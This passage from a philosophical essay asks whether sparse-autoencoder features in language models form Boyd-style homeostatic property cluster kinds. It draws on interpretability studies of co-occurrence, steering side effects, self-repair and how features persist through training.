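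Many categories may need several latents at once. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) notes that a category such as "noun" combines several lexical, grammatical and distributional properties, which need not match a single latent. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes four latents that were active on the word "growing", the top two of which captured the "-ing" form of "grow". In most cases more latents are active, and some are hard to interpret as part of the word's meaning. These findings support including companion latents in the property family and letting a feature use more than one direction.

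### Is the clustering contingent?

Boyd requires the clustering to be a contingent fact, not a logical necessity, and this requirement seems hard to meet in a fixed network. The weights and the input determine every activation and output by arithmetic. In the one-layer model, we can calculate $w$ without running any text, so the link between the direction and its effect on the logits looks mathematically necessary.

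The comparison with triangles is misleading, because the weights could have been different. A direction raises the scores of Arabic characters only in combination with particular weights, and we have to examine the network to find out what they are. The effects of any mechanism follow once we assume the mechanism. If we knew a tiger's genes, its surroundings and the laws of physics, for example, we might be able to deduce its stripes, but this wouldn't make it a truth of logic that tigers are striped.

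Training adjusts the weights to fit patterns in text. Arabic text usually continues in Arabic, so a network predicts better if it raises the scores of Arabic characters after seeing some. If an English translation had followed every Arabic word in the data, training would presumably have linked Arabic triggers to English output. The second transformer supports part of this reply, since it developed a similar latent from different starting weights. But it learned from the same data, so the comparison doesn't show what other data would have produced.

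The appeal to training is also limited, because it shows only that the whole model could have lacked the link between trigger and effect. But on the main reading, the members are occasions within one model, which all share the same weights. The clustering can vary among them only if a link can hold on one occasion and fail on another.

Context makes this possible, even in a one-layer model. Suppose a latent adds 3 to the logit of every Arabic token, which multiplies the odds of an Arabic token coming next by $e^3 \approx 20$. If the rest of the network gives Arabic a probability of 30%, the latent raises it to about 90%, but if the rest gives it 0.01%, the latent raises it to only about 0.2%. The latent's direction and weights are the same in both cases. Bricken and colleagues recognised that other features could cancel a latent's effect, but concluded from their tests with real text that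 this wasn't a serious problem for the Arabic latent.

In deeper models, later layers apply further nonlinear steps, so the same change can have different effects in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument that larger activations have larger effects in such models. Hoang's finding that few latents have consistent effects across contexts suggests that this variation is common.

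How reliably the latent's activity indicates Arabic also depends on both the weights and the text that people give the model. If Arabic were ten times rarer in that text, and the latent responded to each type of token exactly as before, Arabic's share of the tokens that activate it would fall from 81% to about 30%. Correct responses would become much rarer, while false alarms would stay almost as numerous.

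Variation across contexts answers the objection, but it makes the links contingent only by making them less reliable. If a latent raised the probability of a word in one context and lowered it in the next, the connection would be contingent but there would be no cluster. The account fits features whose links usually hold but can sometimes fail.

Part of the objection holds because some of the links are true by definition. A latent's strength is defined as how well the activations match its encoder direction, so being active and matching that direction should count as one property. Similarly, if researchers define the trigger as whatever the activating passages have in common, they can't present the match between trigger and activity as a discovery. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* makes a related criticism, that the primary evidence for an SAE feature depends on the procedure that found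 it. The Unicode test avoids this circularity for Arabic script. For a vaguer trigger such as fantasy games, researchers need to settle on a description before testing it on new text.

### Has anyone made this claim before?

Nobody appears to have argued in print that the features inside neural networks are homeostatic property cluster kinds, though philosophers have applied other philosophical ideas to features. Williams and colleagues recommend the literature on mechanistic explanation as a guide to dividing networks into parts. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) uses structuralism, a family of views about what we can learn about the world's structure from scientific theories, to examine whether networks discover real structure or construct useful features.

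Others have connected machine learning with natural kinds, but they weren't discussing internal features. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites Boyd when discussing patterns in data that networks can use but people can't understand. Those patterns are contents in the sense used earlier, not vehicles. David Watson claimed that some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds. According to HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, Tom Sterkenburg replied that they can't, because nobody can guarantee in general that they will succeed. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which are also used to look for structure without labelled answers.

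The nearest precedent in AI is *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), which applies Boyd's account to general intelligence. Reynolds argues that general intelligence is a set of abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and the mechanisms that keep those abilities present under stress. A system that scored well one day but lost its abilities after a delay would not qualify. He therefore proposes testing a system's abilities, changing the conditions, testing again and measuring how well the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives. A similar test for a feature would check whether its trigger and output effect still occur together on unfamiliar text.

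Reynolds also had to choose between the level of the individual and that of the population. Abilities cluster within one person, but schooling and shared culture also shape how they cluster across a population. He judges each AI system separately and treats the population as background, warning that merging the two levels would obscure what a single system can sustain. On the main reading of features, we similarly study one model and leave comparisons between models for later. But the members of his kind are whole systems, whereas the members of a feature kind are occasions within one system.

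Psychologists' use of the word "concept" has provoked a related dispute. Edouard Machery adopted Boyd's idea that a natural kind is the largest class whose members tend to share many scientifically relevant properties because of some causal mechanism. He argued that "concept" covers three separate natural kinds of stored knowledge: prototypes, which record typical features; exemplars, which record particular instances; and theories, which record causes and similar connections. He therefore concluded that psychologists should stop using the word.

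Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, replies that Machery sorted knowledge by the wrong properties, namely what the knowledge is about and how people compute with it. Löhr thinks that functional integration, or how pieces of information are connected in memory, matters more because it determines when people retrieve them. He argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories don't differ in the relevant way, so psychologists have no reason yet to abandon "concept". He also notes that Machery's 2009 book, which develops the argument in most detail, doesn't address the requirement of a causal mechanism.

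Machery defines a kind as the largest class whose members share the relevant properties. In the Arabic-script case, that class might include the "al-" tokens, even though the main latent doesn't fire on them. The kind would then be larger than the set of occasions on which that latent is active.

The dispute also shows why the general category "feature" needs separate treatment. Researchers call something a feature if it detects a property of the input or if it pushes the output in a particular direction. Someone following Machery could argue that these are two kinds and that the term "feature" should be dropped. Someone following Löhr could reply that both belong to one kind if they are connected to the rest of the network in the same way. Either view could be right even if the Arabic-script feature is an HPC kind.

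## Do the properties of a feature go together?

Boyd required the properties of a kind to occur together in an important number of cases, but he didn't say how to count the cases or how many would be enough. This matters more for features than for tigers, because almost every tiger has most of the typical properties, while researchers often find a feature's trigger without the matching output effect, or the reverse. Researchers can count cases more easily than a zoologist can, by running a model on a large body of text and recording what happens at every token position.

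### Measuring how often properties occur together

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 10,000 token positions, 200 of which have some property, such as being part of a legal citation. A latent is active at 180 positions, including 150 of those 200.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property present | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Property absent | 30 | 9,770 | 9,800 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

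The latent and the property agree at 9,920 positions, or 99.2% of the total. Even a latent that fired at 180 random positions would agree with the property about 96% of the time, because both are usually absent. Better measures correct for chance agreement or ignore the positions where both are absent.

*Precision* is the share of the latent's active positions at which the property is present, which is 150/180 ≈ 0.83. *Recall* is the share of the property's positions at which the latent is active, which is 150/200 = 0.75. A latent with low precision gives many false alarms, and a latent with low recall misses many cases. *Lift* compares precision with how common the property is overall:

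$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{property} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{property})} = \frac{0.83}{0.02} \approx 42$$

A lift of 1 would mean that the latent's activity was unrelated to the property. The Arabic-script latent had a lift of about 620.

*Mutual information* combines all four cells of the table. It measures how much, on average, we reduce our uncertainty about the property by learning whether the latent is active:

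$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $x$ is the state of the latent, $y$ is the state of the property, and each $p$ is a share of the 10,000 positions. The cell where both are present contributes 0.081 bits, and the four cells sum to about 0.084 bits. Without knowing the latent's state, our uncertainty about the property is only 0.141 bits, because the property is rare and we can usually guess that it is absent. Knowing the latent's state removes about 60% of this uncertainty.

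### Co-occurrence as information

The philosopher Manolo Martínez uses the same mathematics to revise Boyd's account in *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism*. He thinks that philosophers often take "occur together" to mean "occur in the same place at the same time", which is too narrow. Without treatment, AIDS begins about ten years after HIV infection on average, yet the two clearly belong to one disease process. On Martínez's proposal, properties co-occur if the presence of one changes the probability of the other, even at a different place or time. A property $F'$ at location $l'$ carries this much information about a property $F$ at location $l$:

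$$\log_2 \frac{P(F \text{ at } l \mid F' \text{ at } l')}{P(F \text{ at } l)}$$

This is the logarithm of lift, so in the invented example an active latent carries $\log_2 42 \approx 5.4$ bits about the property's presence.

The proposal suits features because their properties occur in different places. The trigger may be several tokens back, the activity is in the middle of the network, and the effect is on the next token. The proposal also doesn't require the trigger to resemble the effect, which matters for some of the experiments below.

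One property usually carries information about several others. To find out how much a property $S$ carries altogether, Martínez takes a weighted sum:

$$I(S) = \sum_{\text{events}} P(\text{event} \mid S) \log_2 \frac{P(\text{event} \mid S)}{P(\text{event})}$$

The properties with the highest $I(S)$ are most diagnostic of the kind. For example, learning that an animal has wings makes it much more likely that it also has a beak and feathers, whereas learning that it has eyes barely changes that likelihood. He then averages $I(S)$ over all the properties, weighting each property by how often it occurs, and suggests the result, $\sum P(S)\,I(S)$, as one measure of how natural a kind is. The higher the value, the more often the kind supports successful inferences.

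For a single latent and a single property, this average equals their mutual information if we count absences as well as presences. In the example, the latent gives 4.1 bits when it is active, but it is active at only 1.8% of positions. It gives about 0.01 bits when it is inactive, so the average is again 0.084 bits.

Rare kinds get low scores on this measure, which is a problem because rarity does not make a category less natural. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the study by Bricken and colleagues, so even a perfect latent for it would score only about 0.014 bits, far below the imperfect latent in the example. A fairer comparison would divide each score by its maximum, giving 1 for the perfect Arabic latent and 0.6 for the invented one.

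### From trigger to activity and back

Precision often looks good in interpretability research because researchers write a latent's label to fit the passages that activate it. Recall is harder to measure because it requires finding relevant text on which the latent stays inactive. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts that shared the semantic properties of a latent's activating examples, and checked whether the latent fired on them. Many easily interpreted latents often failed to fire. People who compared the texts confirmed that the new ones resembled the originals, so bad test texts don't explain the failures.

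Average recall also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven varieties of SAE. One reason is absorption, in which a more specialised latent fires in place of a general one. Absorption could make a cluster look looser than it is, as the "al-" tokens that activated a second Arabic-script latent suggest. A single latent can have poor recall even though some latent for the script fires almost every time.

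### Different triggers and effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared how strongly a latent responds to a concept with how strongly it promotes that concept in the output. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that scored highest when they multiplied the latent's direction by the model's output weights. The latent's input score was the share of its top activating tokens that were on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability and rank of the top token on the list.

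They tested 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in all. Most scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, or low on both. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the team amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero but a high output score, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

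These scores understate the connection between triggers and effects, because they measure only whether the same tokens appear on both sides. A latent that fired on "contact" and promoted only "lenses" would have an input score of zero, even though the two words often appear together. Arad and colleagues found a latent much like this. They also found that amplifying latents with high input scores tended to produce words that often accompany the top token on their lists. Such a trigger and effect do co-occur in Martínez's sense.

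Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared whole descriptions instead of single tokens. They studied about 12,000 latents and neurons in four language models and gave each description two tests:

- **Input:** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent, according to the description, and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more strongly on average.
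- **Output:** The researchers amplified the latent, and separately two random ones, while the model wrote text. A second language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and descriptions based on the tokens a latent promotes or suppresses did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Combining the two kinds of description generally gave the best results on both tests.

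The team also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 latents by hand. In 41% of the pairs, the descriptions were similar. In 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and in another 23% the two described different aspects of the latent that made sense together. For example, one latent fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Only 13% of the pairs had no clear relation. But the comparison included only descriptions that had passed their tests, so the share of unrelated pairs could well be higher for latents in general.

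A latent's effects also help to predict what triggers it. Some latents had never fired on the text used to label them, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues created prompts based on the tokens that each one most promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of such latents in the residual stream, but only 9% in MLP layers. Each latent was tested with up to 1,600 prompts, so some of these successes may have been luck.

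Other latents have effects that are hard to guess from their labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes latents labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself, because they fired most strongly on such text. Amplifying them made one model write in a contemplative voice and another write as "we".

Hoang and colleagues found that how a latent's effect varies across contexts depends partly on its function. Some latents helped the model recall stable facts, such as which country a city is in, and their effects often varied in only a few ways. Others helped with tasks such as copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. Their effects were usually scattered across the vocabulary, as we should expect if the word to be copied changes each time. A copying latent might still have a regular effect if we described it as raising the probability of whichever word followed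 the current word the last time it appeared, but a comparison of token scores alone would miss this.

### Why correlations don't settle the output effect

A latent may be active whenever the model gives a certain answer and still not contribute to that answer, so we can't measure its effect on the output just by checking whether the two tend to occur together in ordinary text. Because Martínez defines co-occurrence by probabilities, not causes, his measure can't distinguish latents that contribute to the answer from those that don't unless we include experimental results among the events.

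Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Among 39 latents a statistical method selected for the task, removing the top-ranked one made almost no difference, while removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their main results, but the wider pattern was similar. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they used correlations between latents and answers to predict whether removing a latent would raise or lower the answer's score. When the removal had any effect, these predictions were right only 17–35% of the time. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right 91–97% of the time.

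The correlations did worse than coin-flipping partly because of how they were set up. The predictions used only a latent's activity at the last token, so they implied no change for latents that fired only earlier. But Guo and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose $F(h)$ is the output for activations $h$, and the activations in our data vary only within some subspace $V$. Choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and one observed activation $h_1$, and define a second function:

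$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta^\top (h - h_1)$$

The extra term is zero for every activation we have observed, so we can't use our data to tell the two functions apart. But if we intervene by adding a vector $u$ to the activations, the effects predicted by the two functions differ by $\zeta^\top u$. This difference can be any number if $u$ points even partly outside $V$, so the correlations don't determine the size or the sign of the effect.

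How much this matters in practice depends on the data. The groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues tested had at most eleven members, so $V$ was tiny compared with the space of possible activations. A larger sample could cover more of the space. Researchers can also avoid the problem by computing gradients or intervening directly. Still, they can't add an output effect to a feature's property family just because the output and the latent's activity vary together. One practical consequence, reported in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), is that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to choose latents for producing it.

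### Firing together and lying together

A feature's companions are also supposed to be part of the cluster. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether latents that fire together also have similar directions. They ran Gemma-2-2B on 50,000 documents, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which of about 16,000 latents in layer 12 fired in each block. They then measured how closely each pair of latents went together, getting the best results with the phi coefficient:

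$$\phi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\;p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of blocks in which each latent fires, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which both do. The numerator is zero if the two latents fire together only as often as they would by chance. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It would be 0.79 for the latent and property in the invented example.

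The team grouped the latents by how often they fired together, and separately by the angles between their directions. The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did after the team shuffled the labels. A simple classifier could also predict a latent's firing group from its direction, 74 standard deviations better than it could from random directions. When the team divided the latents into only two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text.

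These huge numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, since with 16,000 latents even a modest relationship would be highly significant. The agreement also holds only for fairly large groups. Two latents can fire in the same block of 256 tokens without ever firing on the same token, so most of this evidence is about broad topics rather than which features fire together on a particular occasion. Li and colleagues did find that pairs of latents with more similar directions tended to fire together more, though this tendency was weaker in the model's first layer. They don't explain why either pattern exists.

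### Separate latents with overlapping effects

If each latent belonged to its own tight cluster, changing one should affect its own concept but not unrelated ones. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences, controlling and labelling the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of each. They then trained several types of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

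By correlation, the latents looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents, and predictions of a concept kept improving until the team used at least ten. The researchers then chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on each concept, set it to five times its highest observed value, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed. They defined the latent's selectivity as

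$$\frac{\text{size of the effect on its own concept}}{\text{total size of the effects on other concepts}}$$

Amplifying a latent strengthened its own concept, but it usually affected others as well. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of twelve conditions. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. There were eleven possible labels, such as "past tense" or "positive", so if the side effects are summed over the other ten, the average side effect is a little under half as large as the intended one. The best latents were much more selective than average, and a few had a larger effect on their own concept than on all the others combined.

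Oddly, the latents hardly interfered with each other. When Mueller and colleagues amplified two at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the result almost perfectly, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. So each latent contributes separately to the output, but its contribution covers several concepts.

The experiment probably exaggerates how loose the clusters are. Five times a latent's highest value is outside its normal range, and amplifying a single latent is a crude way to change a concept spread over ten or more. Some side effects may also belong to the cluster. Although the concepts were independent in some of the generated data, the language models had learned from ordinary text, where positive words may be more common in some subject areas than in others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether researchers can predict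 side effects from statistics such as which latents usually fire together. Screening latents in advance made steering cleaner in new contexts. Depending on the model, the effects were more consistent or spread less to other latents. If the latents that usually fire with a feature predict a side effect, that side effect arguably belongs in the feature's property family.

### Which properties come apart most often

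The trigger and the output effect are the properties that most often fail to match, at least for single latents in deep models. A latent's activity is usually better evidence of its trigger than the reverse, because latents often stay inactive when their trigger is present. A latent's companions and its direction are related, but the best evidence for this is about broad topics. The Arabic-script latent's trigger and effect match closely, so its properties cluster more tightly than those of a typical latent.

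That latent also came from a one-layer model, where the same latent had to detect the script and influence the output directly. In a deep model, early latents can detect the input and late ones can influence the output, which is the division Arad and colleagues found. A feature there might be a chain of latents in different layers, with the trigger at one end and the effect at the other. The chain could be a fairly tight cluster even if the properties of each latent seemed only loosely linked when it was tested alone. None of these experiments measured the trigger, companions, direction and output effect of a whole chain on the same occasions, as we would need to do to calculate Martínez's measure of naturalness for a real feature.

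## What could hold the properties together?

Boyd's second condition requires that something cause the properties of a kind to keep occurring together. For a feature, the cause could be the circuit that computes and uses it, a process that corrects disturbances while the model runs, or the training that produced the weights. The clustering might also come from regularities in the text, which a sparse autoencoder may pick up even if the network does not use them.

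### Circuits that write and read a feature

A feature's circuit consists of the earlier components that write it into the residual stream and the later ones that read it. The fixed weights of these components are the mechanism already proposed for the Arabic-script feature.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traced part of such a circuit in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "Paris is in Peru" for "Paris is in France". The team scanned the weights for neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They then set each neuron or direction to the activity it has on the partner statement and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell.

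In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. Its output weights promote "true" and "yes" and suppress "false". When the team swapped its activity, the preference, measured in logits and summed over true and false statements, fell from 7.78 to 3.67. In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for a similar share, between 54% and 57%. The team calls these neurons the *core*.

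They also examined 81 later directions that the core could influence across the four models, and 68 depended reliably on its signal. Directions tended to depend more strongly on the core when the weights through which they read the residual stream lined up better with the core's output weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. So fixed connections help to explain why changing one neuron has similar consequences across hundreds of different statements. The alignment predicts which connections are stronger, but not their exact size or whether they help or hinder the right answer.

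This trace begins at the core, so it doesn't show how earlier layers compute whether a statement is true. It explains the link between activity and output effect better than the link between trigger and activity. A circuit could also explain companion features, if the same component writes both features or if one feature is an input to the other.

A circuit can sustain a cluster only if much the same components connect the same trigger to the same effect on many occasions. The existence of a circuit isn't enough, because every direction in the residual stream, even a random one, has components that write to it and components that read from it. Applying this condition also requires a way to decide which components belong to the circuit, which is a separate problem.

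### Repair after damage

Literal homeostasis is more active than this, because it corrects disturbances. The nearest thing in a language model is *self-repair*, in which a model loses a component but keeps some of the behaviour that the component supported. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers, which move information between token positions, and found that another layer compensated. They were surprised that this happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backup components.

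Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended this work to several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the normalisation of the residual stream and partly to late neurons that counteract an earlier component and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

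Ahmad and colleagues think that it does have one. Their argument starts from a weakness of ablation, which tests a component at only one altered value. A single value can't distinguish a backup that switches on in an emergency from a part that responds in proportion all the time. They therefore varied the core's signal by degrees. Suppose a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the average of the two and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ the difference. The team set the neuron to

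$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's value. For each later direction $r$, they measured its contribution $E_r$ to the right answer at several values of $\lambda$. The results lay close to a straight line:

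$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Lines fitted at $\lambda = 1$, $0$ and $-1$ predicted the contributions at $\pm\tfrac12$ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after the signal was lost would have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 68 directions that depended on the core, 52 had a negative slope. The team calls these *counterweights* because they push against the core's signal even in the undisturbed model, and push less as the signal weakens.

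A counterweight can be mistaken for a repair. Suppose the core adds 4 to the score of the right answer and its counterweights subtract 1, giving a total of 3. Removing the core's signal also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. A researcher who expected a loss of 4 might conclude that a backup had supplied the missing 1.

Most of this evidence comes from one task and one token position, although seven of the ten attention heads that the team could test in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 Small followed the same rule. (Attention heads are units that work in parallel within an attention layer.) The same equation also allows for the backups described in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which seem to conflict with the rule because they are dormant until other components disappear. For example, a direction with $\text{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes nothing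 in the intact model and 2 when the core's signal is gone.

A result in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) is harder to fit in. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, as they would if they served to offset the retrieval heads. A group of backup heads also contributed more. But cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't produce the same response, so the backup heads must depend on the retrieval heads indirectly.

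None of this work shows a network restoring a lost feature. A proportional response could still count as regulation, since many control systems work that way. But a counterweight comes after the core, so it can't restore the core's normal activity within a single pass. Instead, it makes the answer depend less on the core. Self-repair therefore stabilises the model's behaviour rather than the cluster of properties that makes up a feature. It can even loosen the cluster, because the usual output can then occur without the feature. A researcher who removes the feature will then underestimate its effect.

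*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the comparison with a thermostat. The researchers compared removing a block from a vision model with making random changes of the same size in the same place. How much the rest of the network compensated depended on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance. A thermostat responds to a fall in temperature whatever the cause. The compensation in the vision model looks more like overlap between parts that do similar jobs.

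Recovery from damaged input is closer to homeostasis. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. The models often still predicted the right continuation. The larger model was more likely to succeed when its internal state at the last position pointed in nearly the same direction as it did on the clean sequence. The model seems to keep this state close to its usual one despite the damage.

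Redundancy is the likely explanation, since the undamaged numbers are usually still enough to infer the rule. Garg and Beck could disable all eight attention heads in any one layer with little loss of average accuracy, so no single layer was responsible for the recovery. They also moved the internal state a quarter of the way from its clean value towards its damaged one. The output changed about as much as a linear approximation predicts, whether or not the model recovered from the full damage. This gives no sign of a separate corrective process triggered by damage.

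### Training as a form of selection

A circuit explains why a feature's properties recur in a finished model, but not why the model has that circuit. Training builds the circuit by strengthening connections that improve the model's predictions and weakening those that make them worse. This resembles natural selection, one of the causes that keep tigers alike, except that training ends, and from then on only the fixed weights hold the feature's properties together.

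In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this selection in two small public models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used seven checkpoints (saved copies) of each model, from step 0, before training, to step 143,000, at the end. At every checkpoint they trained a new SAE on each of four layers. They then ran the SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens and matched latents from one checkpoint to the next if their activations correlated at 0.5 or higher. A chain of these matches is a latent's life history.

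Only a few latents had long histories. The team found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one that were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and called them *persistent carriers*. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present. At that point the smaller model still predicted text badly, with a loss above 5 nats compared with about 2.9 at the end. (Each extra nat means that the model gives the right token about 2.7 times less probability, on a geometric average.)

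To find out how much the models relied on the carriers, the team removed all of them at once from all four layers. They compared the resulting increase in loss with the effect of removing similar numbers of two other types of latent. *Non-persistent roots* held similar positions to the carriers in the hierarchy of firing patterns but had no stable history. *Leaves* were at the bottom of the hierarchy, with no other latent's firing pattern inside their own. The table gives the increases in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

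| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the carriers did the most damage in both models. A rise of 0.90 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the right token fell to about 41% of its previous value. When the team removed latents one at a time, it found no such difference between the levels of the hierarchy, so the carriers seem to matter as a group.

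The evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker. The intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap in the smaller model and are far apart in the larger one. But in the larger model the leaves have a larger effect than the non-persistent roots, which the smaller model's results give no reason to expect.

A further analysis of the smaller model complicates the comparison with features such as the one for Arabic script. Stecher and colleagues divided the carriers into 32 whose labels seemed reasonably reliable and 19 that were hard to interpret. Many of the 19 responded to broken characters and other fragments left by text encoding. Removing the 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the 32 interpretable ones raised it by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the latents whose removal affects the model are mostly not ones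 that anybody would name after a concept.

The SAEs were also trained on little data, at most about 256,000 activation vectors each, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a one-layer model. Stecher and colleagues counted a latent as active only if it fired on at least 0.5% of tokens. That would exclude a latent as rare as the Arabic-script one, which fired on less than 0.2% of tokens in its own training data. But the number of carriers varied by no more than 12% when Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis on copies of the models trained from different random weights. They describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim to have found what causes the carriers to form.

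A latent that fires on many kinds of token at step 1,000 is much more likely to survive than one that fires on few. In the smaller model, 43% of latents in the quarter with the most varied firing patterns lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% in the quarter with the least varied. The team proposes that broad features are harder to lose because they receive corrections from more of the training text. Broad latents may also be easier for a new SAE to find again, which would raise their survival rate even if training didn't favour them.

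Training can destroy a cluster of features it built earlier if the reorganisation reduces the loss. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents in the last layer of the smaller model fell from 612 to 39, while the model's predictions kept improving. None of the carriers at the end of training came from that layer.

### A feature that changes during training

The carriers' firing patterns settled much earlier than their directions. At step 1,000, a typical carrier fired on much the same tokens as at the end, but its direction was close to random relative to its final one. The team could also predict from firing patterns at step 1,000 which latents would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other latent, the prediction ranked the future carrier higher about four times out of five.

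Part of this pattern comes from the method. The team matched latents by when they fired, so a latent needed a fairly stable firing pattern to count as a carrier but did not need a stable direction. Each checkpoint also had its own SAE, so some of the change in direction may reflect differences between the SAEs.

Some drift is also to be expected because the residual stream has no preferred axes. If training gradually rotates a feature's direction and adjusts the weights that read it to compensate, the feature does the same job as before. This explanation fits a test in which Stecher and colleagues gave each carrier in the finished models its direction from step 1,000. The change raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, at least as much as removing the carriers did, so the later weights could not use the old directions. The connection between writers and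 readers may therefore last through training while the direction that carries information between them changes.

Boyd's condition on change over time allows for this, because he identifies a kind by its history. Direction would be a property that changes during training, like body size in tigers. This extends the main reading from one trained model to a series of checkpoints, each developed from the one before. The checkpoints share a single causal history, as Magnus's token-HPC kinds require.

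But Stecher and colleagues identified latents by similarity, not descent. A zoologist who matched tigers from different centuries by their stripes could mistake an unrelated striped animal for a descendant. To show that a feature has persisted through training, researchers would have to follow the weights that write and read it from one training step to the next. The condition also makes it hard to say when a feature has become a different one. If a latent's firing pattern had drifted while its direction stayed fixed, Stecher and colleagues would have recorded one latent disappearing and another appearing, but someone who tracked directions would have recorded a single latent that came to fire on different inputs.

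### Similar scores from random networks

About a third of the carriers were weakly active at step 0, when the weights were still random, so some of the clustering may have nothing to do with training. Applying an SAE to an untrained network would help check this.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the resulting activations, had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE, and tested how well the labels predicted which tokens activated each latent. In many settings, labels for the random networks were about as accurate as labels for the trained ones. In a control where the same word received a new random vector each time it appeared,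 the labels were little better than chance.

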